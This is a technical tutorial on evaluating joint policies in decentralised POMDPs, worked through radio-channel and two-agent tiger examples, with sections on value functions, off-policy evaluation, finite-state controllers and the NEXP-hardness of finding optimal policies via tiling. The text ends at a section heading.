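# Evaluating decentralised policies under partial observability: joint value functions and the value of information

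## The model, and four things that evaluating a team can mean

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a mathematical model of a team whose members share one reward but each see only their own observations. Researchers use it where the members cannot freely pool what they see. Oliehoek and Spaan (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, mention rovers choosing which samples to collect on Mars, routers forwarding packets, and queues that accept a job or pass it on. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied the model in 2002 as a planning problem. It has since become a standard model for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward.

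### The parts of the model

Time runs in discrete steps. In the definition that Amato (2024) gives in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a Dec-POMDP consists of

- a finite set of $n$ agents;
- a finite set $S$ of states, the possible conditions of the world, with a probability distribution $b_0$ over the starting state;
- a finite set $A_i$ of actions for each agent $i$, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action $a$;
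- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives one number for the whole team;
- a finite set $O_i$ of observations for each agent, where one observation per agent makes up a joint observation $o$;
- an observation function $O(a,s',o)$, the probability of joint observation $o$ once joint action $a$ has led to $s'$;
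- a horizon $H$, the number of steps over which reward adds up.

If a task has no fixed end, the horizon is infinite, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite.

Each agent receives only its own component of the joint observation and does not see the other agents' actions or the reward. Oliehoek and Spaan explain that a visible reward could leak information about the state, so the model requires all of an agent's information to come from its observations.

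What agent $i$ has to go on is therefore its private history $h_i$, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. One such sequence for every agent makes a joint history $h$. A policy $\pi_i$ maps agent $i$'s private histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and the part of it that applies at a single time step is a decision rule. A joint policy $\pi$ is one policy per agent. Its probabilities multiply:

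$$\pi(a \mid h)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Decentralisation enters the model through this product, which requires agent 1 to behave the same way in any two joint histories that differ only in what agent 2 saw. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history. Oliehoek and Spaan prove that when the horizon is finite, at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic, so randomising cannot improve on the best deterministic joint policy.

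The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. The value of a joint policy is its expected return,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,b_0,\pi\Big],$$

where the expectation averages over everything chance decides: the starting state, the transitions, the observations and any randomness in the policies.

A small case helps here. Two transmitters share one radio channel for a single time slot, so $H=1$. Each has a packet in its buffer with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and each sees only its own buffer. (Some versions of the model, this one included, give every agent a first observation before it acts.) A transmitter with a packet can send it or hold it. The team earns 1 if exactly one packet goes out, and 0 if none does or if two collide. The state is the pair of buffers, a private history is one look at one's own buffer, and a policy comes down to what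 a transmitter does when it has a packet. That leaves four deterministic joint policies, whose values here stand beside those for a quieter channel where packets are rarer:

| Transmitter 1 | Transmitter 2 | Value, packet probability 0.6 | Value, packet probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sends | sends | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| sends | holds | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| holds | sends | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| holds | holds | 0 | 0 |

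The 0.48 is the chance that exactly one buffer is full, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4.

### Belief, when there is only one agent

With one agent, the model reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the agent can replace its history with a compact substitute, the probability of each state given that history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give the example of a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The robot starts with equal probability in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. A successful move from cell 2 would have reached the goal, so the robot probably did not start there, and the probabilities for the four cells become 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After another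 move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

These four numbers are the robot's belief $b$, a probability distribution over states. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b^{a,o}(s')=\frac{O(a,s',o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

The update uses only the old belief, the last action and the new observation. The robot can discard the rest of its history without loss because states in these models have the Markov property, meaning that once the current state is fixed, the future does not depend on how the world got there. The past is useful only for what it reveals about the current state, and the belief already contains all of that. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

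An agent with a sufficient statistic can plan backwards from the end. Let $V_k(b)$ be the most it can expect to earn with $k$ steps left and belief $b$, and set $V_0=0$. Then

$$V_k(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\sum_o\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V_{k-1}(b^{a,o})\Big].$$

With one step left, the agent picks the action with the best expected immediate reward. With two steps left, it also takes into account the one-step value of the belief that would follow each possible observation. The function $V_k$ assigns a value to each belief regardless of how the agent reached it, which is the usual meaning of "value function".

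Beliefs form a continuum, so no table can list $V_k$ for all of them. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik showed that with finitely many steps left, $V_k$ is piecewise linear and convex, so a finite set of linear functions can represent it. Any fixed plan for the remaining steps has some value in each state, and its value at a belief $b$ is the average of those values weighted by $b$, which is linear in $b$. $V_k$ is the value of the best plan at each belief, so it is the maximum of finitely many such linear functions. Kaelbling explains the convexity intuitively by noting that an agent unsure of the state cannot choose an action that suits it well, and so tends to earn less than an agent that is nearly certain.

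### The joint belief, which nobody on the team can compute

The corresponding quantity for a team is the joint belief, the distribution over states given every agent's history. If one controller received all observations immediately, it could update the joint belief with the formula above, and the team's problem would be an ordinary POMDP, called the centralised POMDP. The controller could then plan using this single belief, though the combined observations might still not reveal the state with certainty.

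No agent can carry out that update during execution of a Dec-POMDP, because it requires the joint action and the joint observation and, as Oliehoek and Spaan point out, the agents have access to neither. In the channel example, the joint belief would assign probability 1 to the actual state of both buffers. Transmitter 2 is certain only of its own buffer and can only assign probability 0.6 to the other being full.

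A private belief over states is not an adequate replacement. Suppose transmitter 2 has a packet. Its belief about the other buffer is the same whatever policy its partner follows, yet it should send exactly when its partner holds. An agent on a team has to predict its partners' behaviour as well as the world, and that behaviour depends on their policies and on histories the agent has not seen.

### Training together, acting apart

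When agents cannot share information while they act, a designer can often still use their joint information to prepare their policies. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), and after training each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the team theory of the 1950s and 1960s, in which Marschak, Radner and others worked out a solution for a whole team and then assigned each member a part. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and applies the term to any use during learning of information or coordination that is unavailable during execution, such as the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of value.

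The planning form of the problem assumes that the model is known. Oliehoek and Spaan assume a planner that has $T$, $O$ and $R$ in full, computes a joint policy offline and distributes it to the agents, who only execute it. This planner can compute the joint belief for every possible joint history, but it cannot know which history will occur.

The learning form has no such model to calculate with. The agents act, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm receives only samples of observations, actions, rewards and perhaps the simulator's hidden state. A planner computes $V(\pi)$ exactly by summing over states and observations, whereas a learner averages samples, so its estimate of the same quantity has sampling error. Many learning methods also train a critic, an estimate of future return used during training to judge which of a policy's actions were good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)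 describes CTDE as the dominant approach to cooperative learning, and as a design principle covering many algorithms, in which the critic may use the global state and all agents' actions because it is not used in execution. *MD-BED* (2026), a paper on teams that design experiments, likewise treats CTDE as a rule that specifies who has which information and when, but leaves the architecture and the optimiser open.

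Designers can also centralise execution if communication is good enough, or train each agent separately from the start. Amato writes that centralised execution can earn more reward, but that the joint action and observation spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### Four questions

To ask how good a team is can be to ask any of these:

- (a) What does this joint policy earn?
- (b) How far is that from the best possible?
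- (c) What was one decision worth?
- (d) Does the result hold under other conditions or with other partners?

Question (a), finding $V(\pi)$, is the easiest because the joint policy is fixed and there is nothing to optimise. States and joint histories then evolve with known probabilities, so an evaluator can either sum the expected rewards or run the team many times and average the total reward. For the policy where both transmitters send, $V(\pi) = 0.48$.

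Answering (b) requires the maximum value over all joint policies, and finding it is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can do it in general. In the channel the maximum is 0.60, so the policy where both send falls 0.12 short. On larger problems, researchers tend to compare policies with a benchmark they can compute. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses maintenance problems small enough for a near-optimal centralised solution. Four components deteriorate, agents decide when to inspect and repair them, and the system works as long as some minimum number of components does. When the system needed all four, decentralised learning algorithms fell short of the centralised solution by 0.3% on average. When it needed only one, the average shortfall was 10.3%, and even the best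 algorithm fell 6.3% short. Earlier studies had gone up to 100 components but compared their agents only with heuristic rules, which are not guaranteed to be near-optimal.

A centralised reference can also overstate how much a team could improve. A controller that saw both buffers of the channel would fail only when both were empty, and would earn 0.84. The policy where both transmitters send earns 0.36 less, but a better decentralised policy could recover only 0.12 of that. No team that acts on private observations can recover the other 0.24, however well it plans or learns.

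Question (c) is hard because the reward goes to the team as a whole, while the effect of one agent's action depends on what the others do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists this among the main challenges of multi-agent learning. The same difficulty arises in gathering information. In *MD-BED*, the value of one member's experiment depends on what the rest of the team will find out. When transmitter 2 has a packet, sending instead of holding lowers the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.4 if its partner always sends when it can, but raises it from 0 to 1 if its partner always holds. The usual formal tool is the action value $Q^\pi(h,a)$, which Amato defines as the value of taking joint action $a$ at joint history $h$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Because it evaluates all the agents' actions together, at a history no single agent knows,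 a further step is needed to evaluate one agent's action.

For (d), the evaluator has to choose new partners or conditions and test again, because $V(\pi)$ contains no information about any outside the original set-up. Training does not usually help. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) writes the self-play objective as the expected return of a single joint policy, and nothing in that formula rewards an agent for working well with an unfamiliar partner. Suppose one training run settles on "transmitter 1 sends, transmitter 2 holds" and another settles on the reverse. Both teams earn 0.60 in self-play, where agents keep their training partners. In cross-play, where agents are paired with partners from the other run, one mixed pair earns 0.48 and the other earns nothing. A change in conditions can also reorder the policies. When the packet probability drops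 to 0.3, the policy where both send goes from second best to best.

### The value of information

The 0.24 that no private policy can recover is an example of the value of information, which is the rise in the best achievable expected return when agents gain some information and re-plan to use it. For a single decision maker, *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines it as the value of an optimal policy that can use the information minus the value of an optimal policy that cannot. In its example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has an expected utility of 77 with an ordinary forecast and 91 with perfect knowledge of the weather. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 14, which is the most any better forecast could be worth. The value is never negative, since the agent can ignore what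 it learns, and it is zero if the agent would do the same thing regardless.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* discusses two of the other measures that decision analysts use for people who care about risk, the increase in expected utility and the highest price worth paying for information. A Dec-POMDP team maximises expected return, so the difference in return is enough.

*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates David Blackwell's theorem that garbling a signal (passing it through added noise) can never raise the expected utility of a decision maker who responds optimally, whatever the decision problem. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) extends this ordering of information sources to teams and concludes that more information cannot hurt a team.

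That guarantee applies to the best joint policy, so it depends on the re-planning. If transmitter 2 sees its partner's buffer but keeps to the old policy, in which transmitter 1 sends and transmitter 2 holds, the return stays at 0.60. If transmitter 2 re-plans and sends whenever its partner has nothing, the return rises to 0.84, so in this case a one-way link raises the return as much as full pooling does. But if both transmitters see both buffers and each re-plans alone, both may send when both have packets, and they will collide as before.

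## The two-agent tiger problem: what a joint policy is worth

The radio channel lasts for one slot, so neither transmitter acts on anything it learned earlier. The two-agent tiger problem is a standard small example that runs over several steps. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) adapted it from a single-agent puzzle. It has only two states, and a reader can calculate the value of a three-step plan by hand, but the single-agent idea that each belief has one value already fails in it.

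### Two doors

Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to start on either side. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the left or on the right. Each sound is correct with probability 0.85, independently of what the other agent hears. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and the sounds that follow are random.

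The reward goes to the team as a whole:

| What the two agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

As in any Dec-POMDP, the agents see neither each other's actions nor the reward, so they do not notice when the tiger attacks them, and the run continues. Oliehoek and Spaan remark that it would be more natural to end the run once a door is open, or to let the agents notice what they found.

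Opening a door together is better than opening it alone, whether or not the tiger is behind it. So even an agent that is fairly sure where the tiger is has to predict what its partner will do, and its only evidence for that is the sounds it has heard itself.

### A three-step plan, valued by hand

In the best joint policy for a horizon of three, both agents listen twice. At the third step, an agent that heard the sound from the same side both times opens the door on the other side, and an agent that heard it once from each side listens again.

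Suppose the tiger is on the left. An agent hears "left" twice with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and opens the treasure door. It hears "right" twice with probability 0.15² = 0.0225 and opens the tiger door. In the remaining 0.255 of cases it hears one of each and listens. The two agents' sounds are independent once the tiger's position is fixed, so their probabilities multiply:

| Third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
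|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.44 |
| One opens the treasure door, one listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.32 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.13 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the tiger door, one listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both open the tiger door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.03 |

The contributions add up to 9.19, and by symmetry the total is the same if the tiger is on the right. Each of the two listening steps has a reward of −2, so the plan is worth 5.19. Oliehoek and Spaan, who searched for the optimum by computer, report 5.1908.

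Small changes to the plan greatly reduce its value. If both agents open a door after hearing a single sound, they choose different doors a quarter of the time, and the step on which they open is worth −12.18. If they listen twice but only agent 1 may open a door, the last step is worth 3.72 instead of 9.19. More than half of the team's gain at the last step therefore comes from letting agent 2 open a door as well, even though the agents have not shared what they heard.

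Adding a fourth step lowers the optimum to 4.80, because every step carries a penalty and the extra sound does not quite make up for it. In the best four-step policy, each agent listens three times and opens a door only if all three sounds agree. The agents would earn 3.19 if they followed the three-step plan and then listened once more.

Nair and colleagues also tried a second reward table, in which the team receives no penalty if both agents open the right-hand door and find the tiger. This raises the value of the three-step plan only from 5.19 to 5.20, because the agents almost never make that mistake together. But a team that ignores what it hears and opens the right-hand door every time now receives 20 or 0 with equal probability at each step, for an expected total of 30 over three steps. The original plan is therefore at least 24.8 below the best possible value, even though its own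 value has hardly changed.

### The general recursion

The hand calculation used the symmetry of the problem. For an arbitrary deterministic joint policy, an evaluator can work backwards from the last step. Let $V_\pi(s,h)$ be the reward the team expects from now on if the world is in state $s$ and the joint history is $h$, and write $a=\pi(h)$ for the joint action that the policies choose there. Then

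$$V_\pi(s,h)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\sum_{o}T(s,a,s')\,O(a,s',o)\,V_\pi(s',hao),$$

where $hao$ is the history $h$ extended by the joint action and the joint observation, and the future term is zero at the last step. Averaging $V_\pi(s,h)$ over the starting states, with $h$ still empty, gives $V(\pi)$. The function needs both arguments because the history determines what the agents do, while the state determines what they earn for it and what they hear next.

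When the tiger is on the left, the team's expected reward from the last two steps of the three-step plan depends on what each agent heard after the first. It is 14.70 if both heard "left", −10.78 if they heard different sounds, and −30.33 if both heard "right". These cases have probabilities 0.7225, 0.255 and 0.0225, so the weighted average is 7.19. Adding the first step's reward of −2 gives 5.19 again.

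The computation needed to evaluate a joint policy grows with the number of histories. With two sounds per agent there are four joint observations, so after $t$ steps there are $4^t$ joint observation histories. A deterministic policy fixes the actions for each history, so they don't add to the count. For three steps, the evaluator computes one value for each pair of state and history, or 2 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 42 values. In general, according to Oliehoek and Spaan, evaluating one joint policy takes computation of order $|S|\cdot|O|^H$, where $|O|$ is the number of joint observations.

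They also advise storing each intermediate result, because the same pair of state and history can follow from several earlier states. Nair and colleagues state that the recursion without such storage requires computation of order $(|S|\cdot|O|)^H$. In a ten-step problem with two states and four joint observations, the last step involves about 524,000 different pairs of state and history, but about 268 million paths lead to them.

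The computation needed to evaluate a joint policy exactly grows exponentially with the horizon, which makes exact evaluation infeasible for long problems, but the number of policies grows much faster. In the three-step tiger problem, each agent can have seven observation histories (one empty, two of length one and four of length two) and has three actions available at each. This gives 3⁷ = 2,187 policies per agent and about 4.8 million joint policies. With a fourth step, there are more than 200 trillion joint policies.

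### Running the team

An evaluator with a simulator can avoid the sum over histories by running the team many times and averaging the returns. The simulator gives each agent only its own observations, so the average estimates the value of the joint policy as the team will execute it.

The number of runs needed depends on how widely the returns are spread. Under the three-step plan, the team's return is usually 16 (52% of runs) or 5 (37%), and sometimes −6. In about 4.4% of runs it is −104 or −105. These runs account for almost 90% of the variance and raise the standard deviation to about 24.5.

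The standard error of an average over $N$ independent runs is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt N$. To get it down to 0.1, the evaluator needs (24.45 / 0.1)², or about 60,000 runs of three steps each, which a computer finishes almost at once. A world with a billion states may take longer to simulate, but if its returns have the same standard deviation, 60,000 runs are still enough. Question (a), what a joint policy earns, is easy in the sense that the number of runs needed depends only on the standard deviation and the target error, not on the number of states or possible histories.

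Small samples are misleading here, though, mostly by making the plan look better than it is. Twenty runs have a 40% chance of including no accident with the tiger, and such samples give an average estimate of about 10.3, twice the plan's true value. The same problem arises for any team whose failures are rare but severe.

### Working from logs

Sometimes nobody can run the team, and the evaluator has only records of what happened when other policies chose the actions. Estimating one policy's value from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation, and it quickly becomes difficult for teams.

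Suppose both agents chose uniformly at random among their three actions in the logged episodes. An episode is direct evidence about the three-step plan only if both agents took the actions the plan prescribes at every step. This requires six matches, each with probability 1/3, so on average one episode in 3⁶ = 729 qualifies.

The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each episode by the ratio of its actions' probability under the plan to their probability under the logging policy. Here the weight is 729 for an episode whose actions match the plan and 0 for all others. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation per episode is about 675, so a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly 45 million episodes, compared with 60,000 in the simulator.

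The exponent is the number of agents times the number of steps, so a third agent would reduce the matching share to one episode in 19,683, and ten steps with two agents would reduce it to one in 3.5 billion. The matching share also depends on how closely the logged behaviour resembles the plan. If each agent had picked the plan's action nine times in ten, 53% of the three-step episodes would match. If the logged agents had only listened, no amount of data would reveal what is behind the doors.

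If the records include the tiger's position, an evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating the accuracy of the sounds and the entries of the reward table from all the episodes, matching or not, and then using the recursion. A few thousand random episodes would be enough for a world this small. The estimate is only as good as the fitted model, though, and in a large world the model may be harder to estimate accurately than the value.

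### Teams that never stop

The recursion starts from the last step, which an infinite horizon doesn't have. A policy that consults the whole history would also need unlimited memory. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2009) instead represents each agent's policy by a finite-state controller with a fixed number of internal nodes. The agent remembers only its current node, which determines its action or a probability for each action. Its next observation then determines which node comes next.

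If $q$ stands for the combination of nodes that the agents occupy, the expected discounted return satisfies

$$V(s,q)=\sum_a P(a\mid q)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',o,q'}T(s,a,s')\,O(a,s',o)\,P(q'\mid q,a,o)\,V(s',q')\Big].$$

Each pair of a state and a joint node has one such equation. The equations are linear in the unknown values, so standard linear algebra solves the system exactly.

The smallest case has one node per agent. Suppose both agents open the left door forever and the discount factor is 0.9. With $x$ for the value when the tiger is on the left and $y$ for the value when it is on the right, the system is

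$$x=-50+0.9\,\tfrac{x+y}{2},\qquad y=20+0.9\,\tfrac{x+y}{2}.$$

Its solution is $x=-185$ and $y=-115$, which average to −150. Two agents that listen forever are worth −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20.

The three-step plan can also be written as a controller if each agent restarts the plan after every third step. Each agent then needs six nodes: one for the start, one for each possible first sound, and one each for opening left, opening right and listening at the third step. With two states and six nodes per agent, the system has 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 equations, and the team's value is 13.45.

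Finding good controllers is much harder than evaluating them. Bernstein and colleagues started a search from a pair of controllers that always opens the left door. Each round added nodes for every possible one-step continuation, removed those that were never useful, and adjusted the rest. After one round, each controller had three nodes and the pair was worth −20, the same as listening forever. After the third round, each had 255 nodes and the pair was still worth −20. The evaluation was exact throughout, so the search caused the entire gap between −20 and 13.45. The only upper bound Bernstein and colleagues had for comparison was 59.8, the value when a single controller receives both agents' observations.

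Limited memory can also make randomness useful. The previous section's result that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal over a finite horizon assumes that agents remember everything. Bernstein and colleagues describe a problem with two states that the agents cannot tell apart, in which memoryless agents do badly unless they choose the same action. If each tosses its own coin, the team loses $R/2$ per step on average, where $R$ is the size of the penalty, and no other independent choice does better in both states. If both follow one shared coin, the average is 0. The shared coin carries no information about the state or the agents' observations, so the agents can agree on a list of tosses before they start. Bernstein and colleagues prove that larger controllers without a shared coin can do just as well. The evaluator's equations stay linear in either case; a shared coin adds its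 state to $q$.

### Two situations with the same belief and different values

The evaluations so far have measured the value of a joint policy from the start of a run. Planners also want to know what a situation partway through a run is worth. The tiger problem shows that the joint belief is not enough to determine this value for a team, although the belief is enough for a single agent.

Suppose the team follows the three-step plan and both agents have listened twice. Compare two ways the sounds could have gone:

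| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Joint belief that the tiger is on the left | Third step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | right, right | 0.5 | Agent 1 opens right, agent 2 opens left | −100 |
| right, left | left, right | 0.5 | Both listen | −2 |

In each row, the four sounds are two lefts and two rights, which cancel, so the joint belief is exactly 50/50. Both rows also have the same policy and one step remaining. Yet the team is about to lose 100 in one row and 2 in the other, so the value cannot be a function of the joint belief alone.

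In the top row, agent 1 is right to open the right-hand door, because it cannot tell that it is in that row. Having heard "left" twice, it believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. It also knows the plan, so it can work out what its partner probably heard: "left" twice with probability 0.70, one of each with probability 0.255, and "right" twice with probability 0.044. Averaged over these cases, opening the door earns 11.06 and listening earns 3.72, even though the team loses 100 in the 4.4% of cases where the partner heard the opposite.

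Nair and colleagues show that once the partners' policies are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose hidden state is the state of the world together with the partners' observation histories. The agent can therefore choose its actions using a belief over that hidden state, and the probabilities in the last paragraph are part of such a belief. Agents can use these beliefs to improve a joint policy one agent at a time, each choosing its best reply to the others until none can improve the policy alone, though the result may be only a local optimum. Such a belief does not provide a value for the team's situation in general, because it changes whenever a partner's policy does.

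Oliehoek, Vlassis and Spaan (2007), in *Properties of the QBG-value function*, introduced this pair of histories as a counterexample to value functions over joint beliefs. In their text, each agent opens the door behind which it heard the tiger. This is evidently a slip, since each agent has good reason to avoid that door, and the policy that Oliehoek and Spaan print elsewhere has each agent open the other one. The argument still holds, because opening different doors gives a reward of −100 whichever agent opens which door.

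The proof also has a subtler problem. It compares action values one step earlier, when each agent has heard a single sound, and the difference cancels there. Whether the first sounds were "left" and "right" or "right" and "left", one continuation leads to the −100 and an equally likely one leads to the −2. At the last step, the value of any given joint action is its expected immediate reward, which depends only on the joint belief. The two rows of the table differ because the agents' private histories lead them to different joint actions.

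The four-step problem closes this gap. Its best policy is for each agent to listen three times and open a door only if all three sounds agree. After two sounds each, the same two pairs of histories both give a joint belief of 50/50, and both agents listen next in either case. If one agent heard "right, left" and the other "left, right", neither can still hear three sounds that agree, so both will listen to the end and the team can expect −4. If one heard "left, left" and the other "right, right", each may still open a door, but they cannot both choose the correct one, and the team can expect −10.78. The values differ even though the joint belief, the joint action and the number of steps left are the same. Oliehoek and Spaan's plot of the optimal values in this problem accordingly has several values above a single joint belief.

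The joint belief leaves out which agent knows what. Two lefts and two rights give the same evidence about the tiger however they are divided between the agents, but an agent's action depends on whether it heard both lefts. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that if the agents could share their observations with a one-step delay, the joint belief would again be enough.

### What an action is worth depends on what the team would have done

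Oliehoek and Spaan prove that even if we assign values to joint histories instead of beliefs, the optimal action value $Q^*(h,a)$ is not well defined before the last step. This value would be the most the team can expect after taking joint action $a$ at joint history $h$. A joint history leaves out nothing that happened, but two teams with the same joint history can take the same joint action and still differ in the best they can expect from then on, because they had different plans for situations that never arose.

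With a single agent this cannot happen, because the planner can pick the best next action separately for each observation that might follow. A team has to choose one decision rule for all joint histories, because no agent knows which one has occurred. Under that rule, agent 1's action cannot depend on what agent 2 has seen. A good rule is a compromise across all the joint histories that might have occurred, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the policies the team has followed so far, including the actions those policies prescribed for observations that did not occur.

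The three-step tiger problem is enough to see this happen. Suppose both agents listened at the first step, agent 1 heard "right", agent 2 heard "left", and both now listen again. Consider two policies that could have produced this:

- Under the cautious policy, both agents always listen at the second step.
- Under the hasty policy, agent 1 always listens at the second step, while agent 2 listens if it heard "left" but opens the left door if it heard "right".

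Agent 2 heard "left", so the two policies have led to the same events. They differ only in what agent 2 would have done if it had heard "right".

Agent 1 does not know which sound agent 2 heard. Suppose agent 1's second sound is "right" again. Under the cautious policy, it can be 97% sure that the tiger is on the right, and the best rule is to open the left door. Under the hasty policy, given these two sounds, there is about a 75% chance that agent 2 also heard "right" at first and opened a door, which would have moved the tiger and made agent 1's second sound pure noise. Agent 1 can then be only 59% sure that the tiger is on the right, and the best rule is to listen.

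The value of listening at the second step changes accordingly. After the cautious policy, with the best rule for the third step, the team can expect −10.78 from its last two steps. After the hasty policy the figure is −6.75. In the history that actually occurred, agent 1's caution happens to be useful, because it keeps the agents from opening different doors. (The hasty policy is much worse overall. It does better only from this one joint history.)

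Oliehoek and Spaan restore a well-defined value by making $Q^*$ a function of both the joint history and the past joint policy, which includes the action under consideration. For each past policy, the planner finds the best decision rule for the next step and each step after it. Working backwards through the pairs of history and past policy yields an optimal joint policy, and it also covers histories that an optimal team would never reach.

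That coverage matters when an agent departs from the plan. Suppose agent 1 opens a door by mistake at the second step of the three-step plan. The written policy maps sounds to actions, so at the third step agent 1 would act on two matching sounds as though the tiger had not moved. But agent 1 knows that it opened the door. If it can assume that its partner has kept to the plan, it can compute a better rule for itself from the policy the team actually followed.

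This method is slow because the number of past joint policies grows so quickly with the horizon. For the first two steps of the tiger problem, each agent has three private histories to plan for, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 joint policies. For the first three steps there are about 4.8 million, and for the first four more than 200 trillion. The planner has to compute values for every one of them and solve a further optimisation over decision rules for each. Oliehoek and Spaan conclude that computing $Q^*$ this way is doubly exponential in the horizon, as is checking every joint policy in turn.

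In the proof, the past policy affects the best continuation only through the probabilities it assigns to joint histories, so past policies that produce the same probabilities can share a value. A planner can therefore use this distribution instead of the past policy, which is the idea behind occupancy states.

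## The tiling problem: why the best joint policy is intractable to find

To learn how far a joint policy falls short of the best one, an evaluator needs the best value for comparison. Some deterministic joint policy is always optimal when the horizon is finite, so in principle a computer can evaluate every deterministic joint policy and keep the winner. The number of candidates soon makes this hopeless. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) gives the number of deterministic policies for agent $i$ as

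$$|A_i|^{(|O_i|^H-1)/(|O_i|-1)}.$$

The exponent is the number of observation histories at which the agent has to choose an action, $1+|O_i|+\dots+|O_i|^{H-1}$. For two agents with three actions and two observations each, as in the tiger problem, the counts are:

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
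| 4 | 15 | 14.3 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that checked a billion joint policies per second would take a little over two days to finish horizon 4 and about 12 trillion years to finish horizon 5. These counts are for policies that leave out the agent's own past actions, which a deterministic policy does not have to list. If a horizon 3 policy had a separate entry for every sequence of actions and observations, it would have 43 entries instead of 7, and each agent would have 3 × 10²⁰ policies.

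A large number of policies does not prove that a problem is hard, though. A single agent with three actions and two observations also has 6 × 10¹⁴ policies at horizon 5, but backward recursion over beliefs finds the best one without listing them all. For teams, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that no method for finding the best joint policy can be efficient on every problem.

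### Checking a proposed policy

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so the proof concerns whether, given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon and a number $K$, some joint policy has a value of at least $K$. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard, because comparing its value with any $K$ answers the question.

The question belongs to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. Here a proposed solution is a joint policy, which has one entry per private history and so can be written out in exponential time. Once the policy is fixed, the computer can treat the team as a single agent that receives joint observations. It computes a belief for each possible sequence of joint observations, adds up the expected rewards and compares the total with $K$, all in exponential time.

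The argument requires the horizon to be smaller than the number of states. Otherwise, a problem description could contain a twenty-digit horizon, and a policy for that many steps would be far too long to write out in exponential time.

Membership in NEXP sets an upper limit on how hard the problem can be. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman showed that it reaches this limit by translating a problem known to be among the hardest in NEXP into a task for two agents.

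### A floor with a million tiles

The tiling problem is to decide whether an $n \times n$ grid can be filled with square tiles of a few given types under three rules. A tile of type $t_0$ must go in the top left corner, tiles placed side by side must form a pair in the list $H$, and tiles placed one above the other must form a pair in the list $V$. A grid filled this way is called a consistent tiling.

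With a black tile and a white tile, and lists that allow only unlike neighbours, the answer is a checkerboard. Other sets of tiles are much harder to arrange. With suitable tiles, each row can record a computer's memory at one moment, and $V$ can require each row to follow from the row above by one step of a program. A consistent tiling then records an entire successful computation.

The problem's description stays short because it contains only the number $n$, not the grid. Writing 1,024 in binary takes 11 digits, but a grid of that width has 1,048,576 cells, and each further digit quadruples the number of cells. Tiling is NEXP-complete, meaning that it is in NEXP and every other problem in NEXP can be efficiently translated into it.

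### From a tiling to a task for two agents

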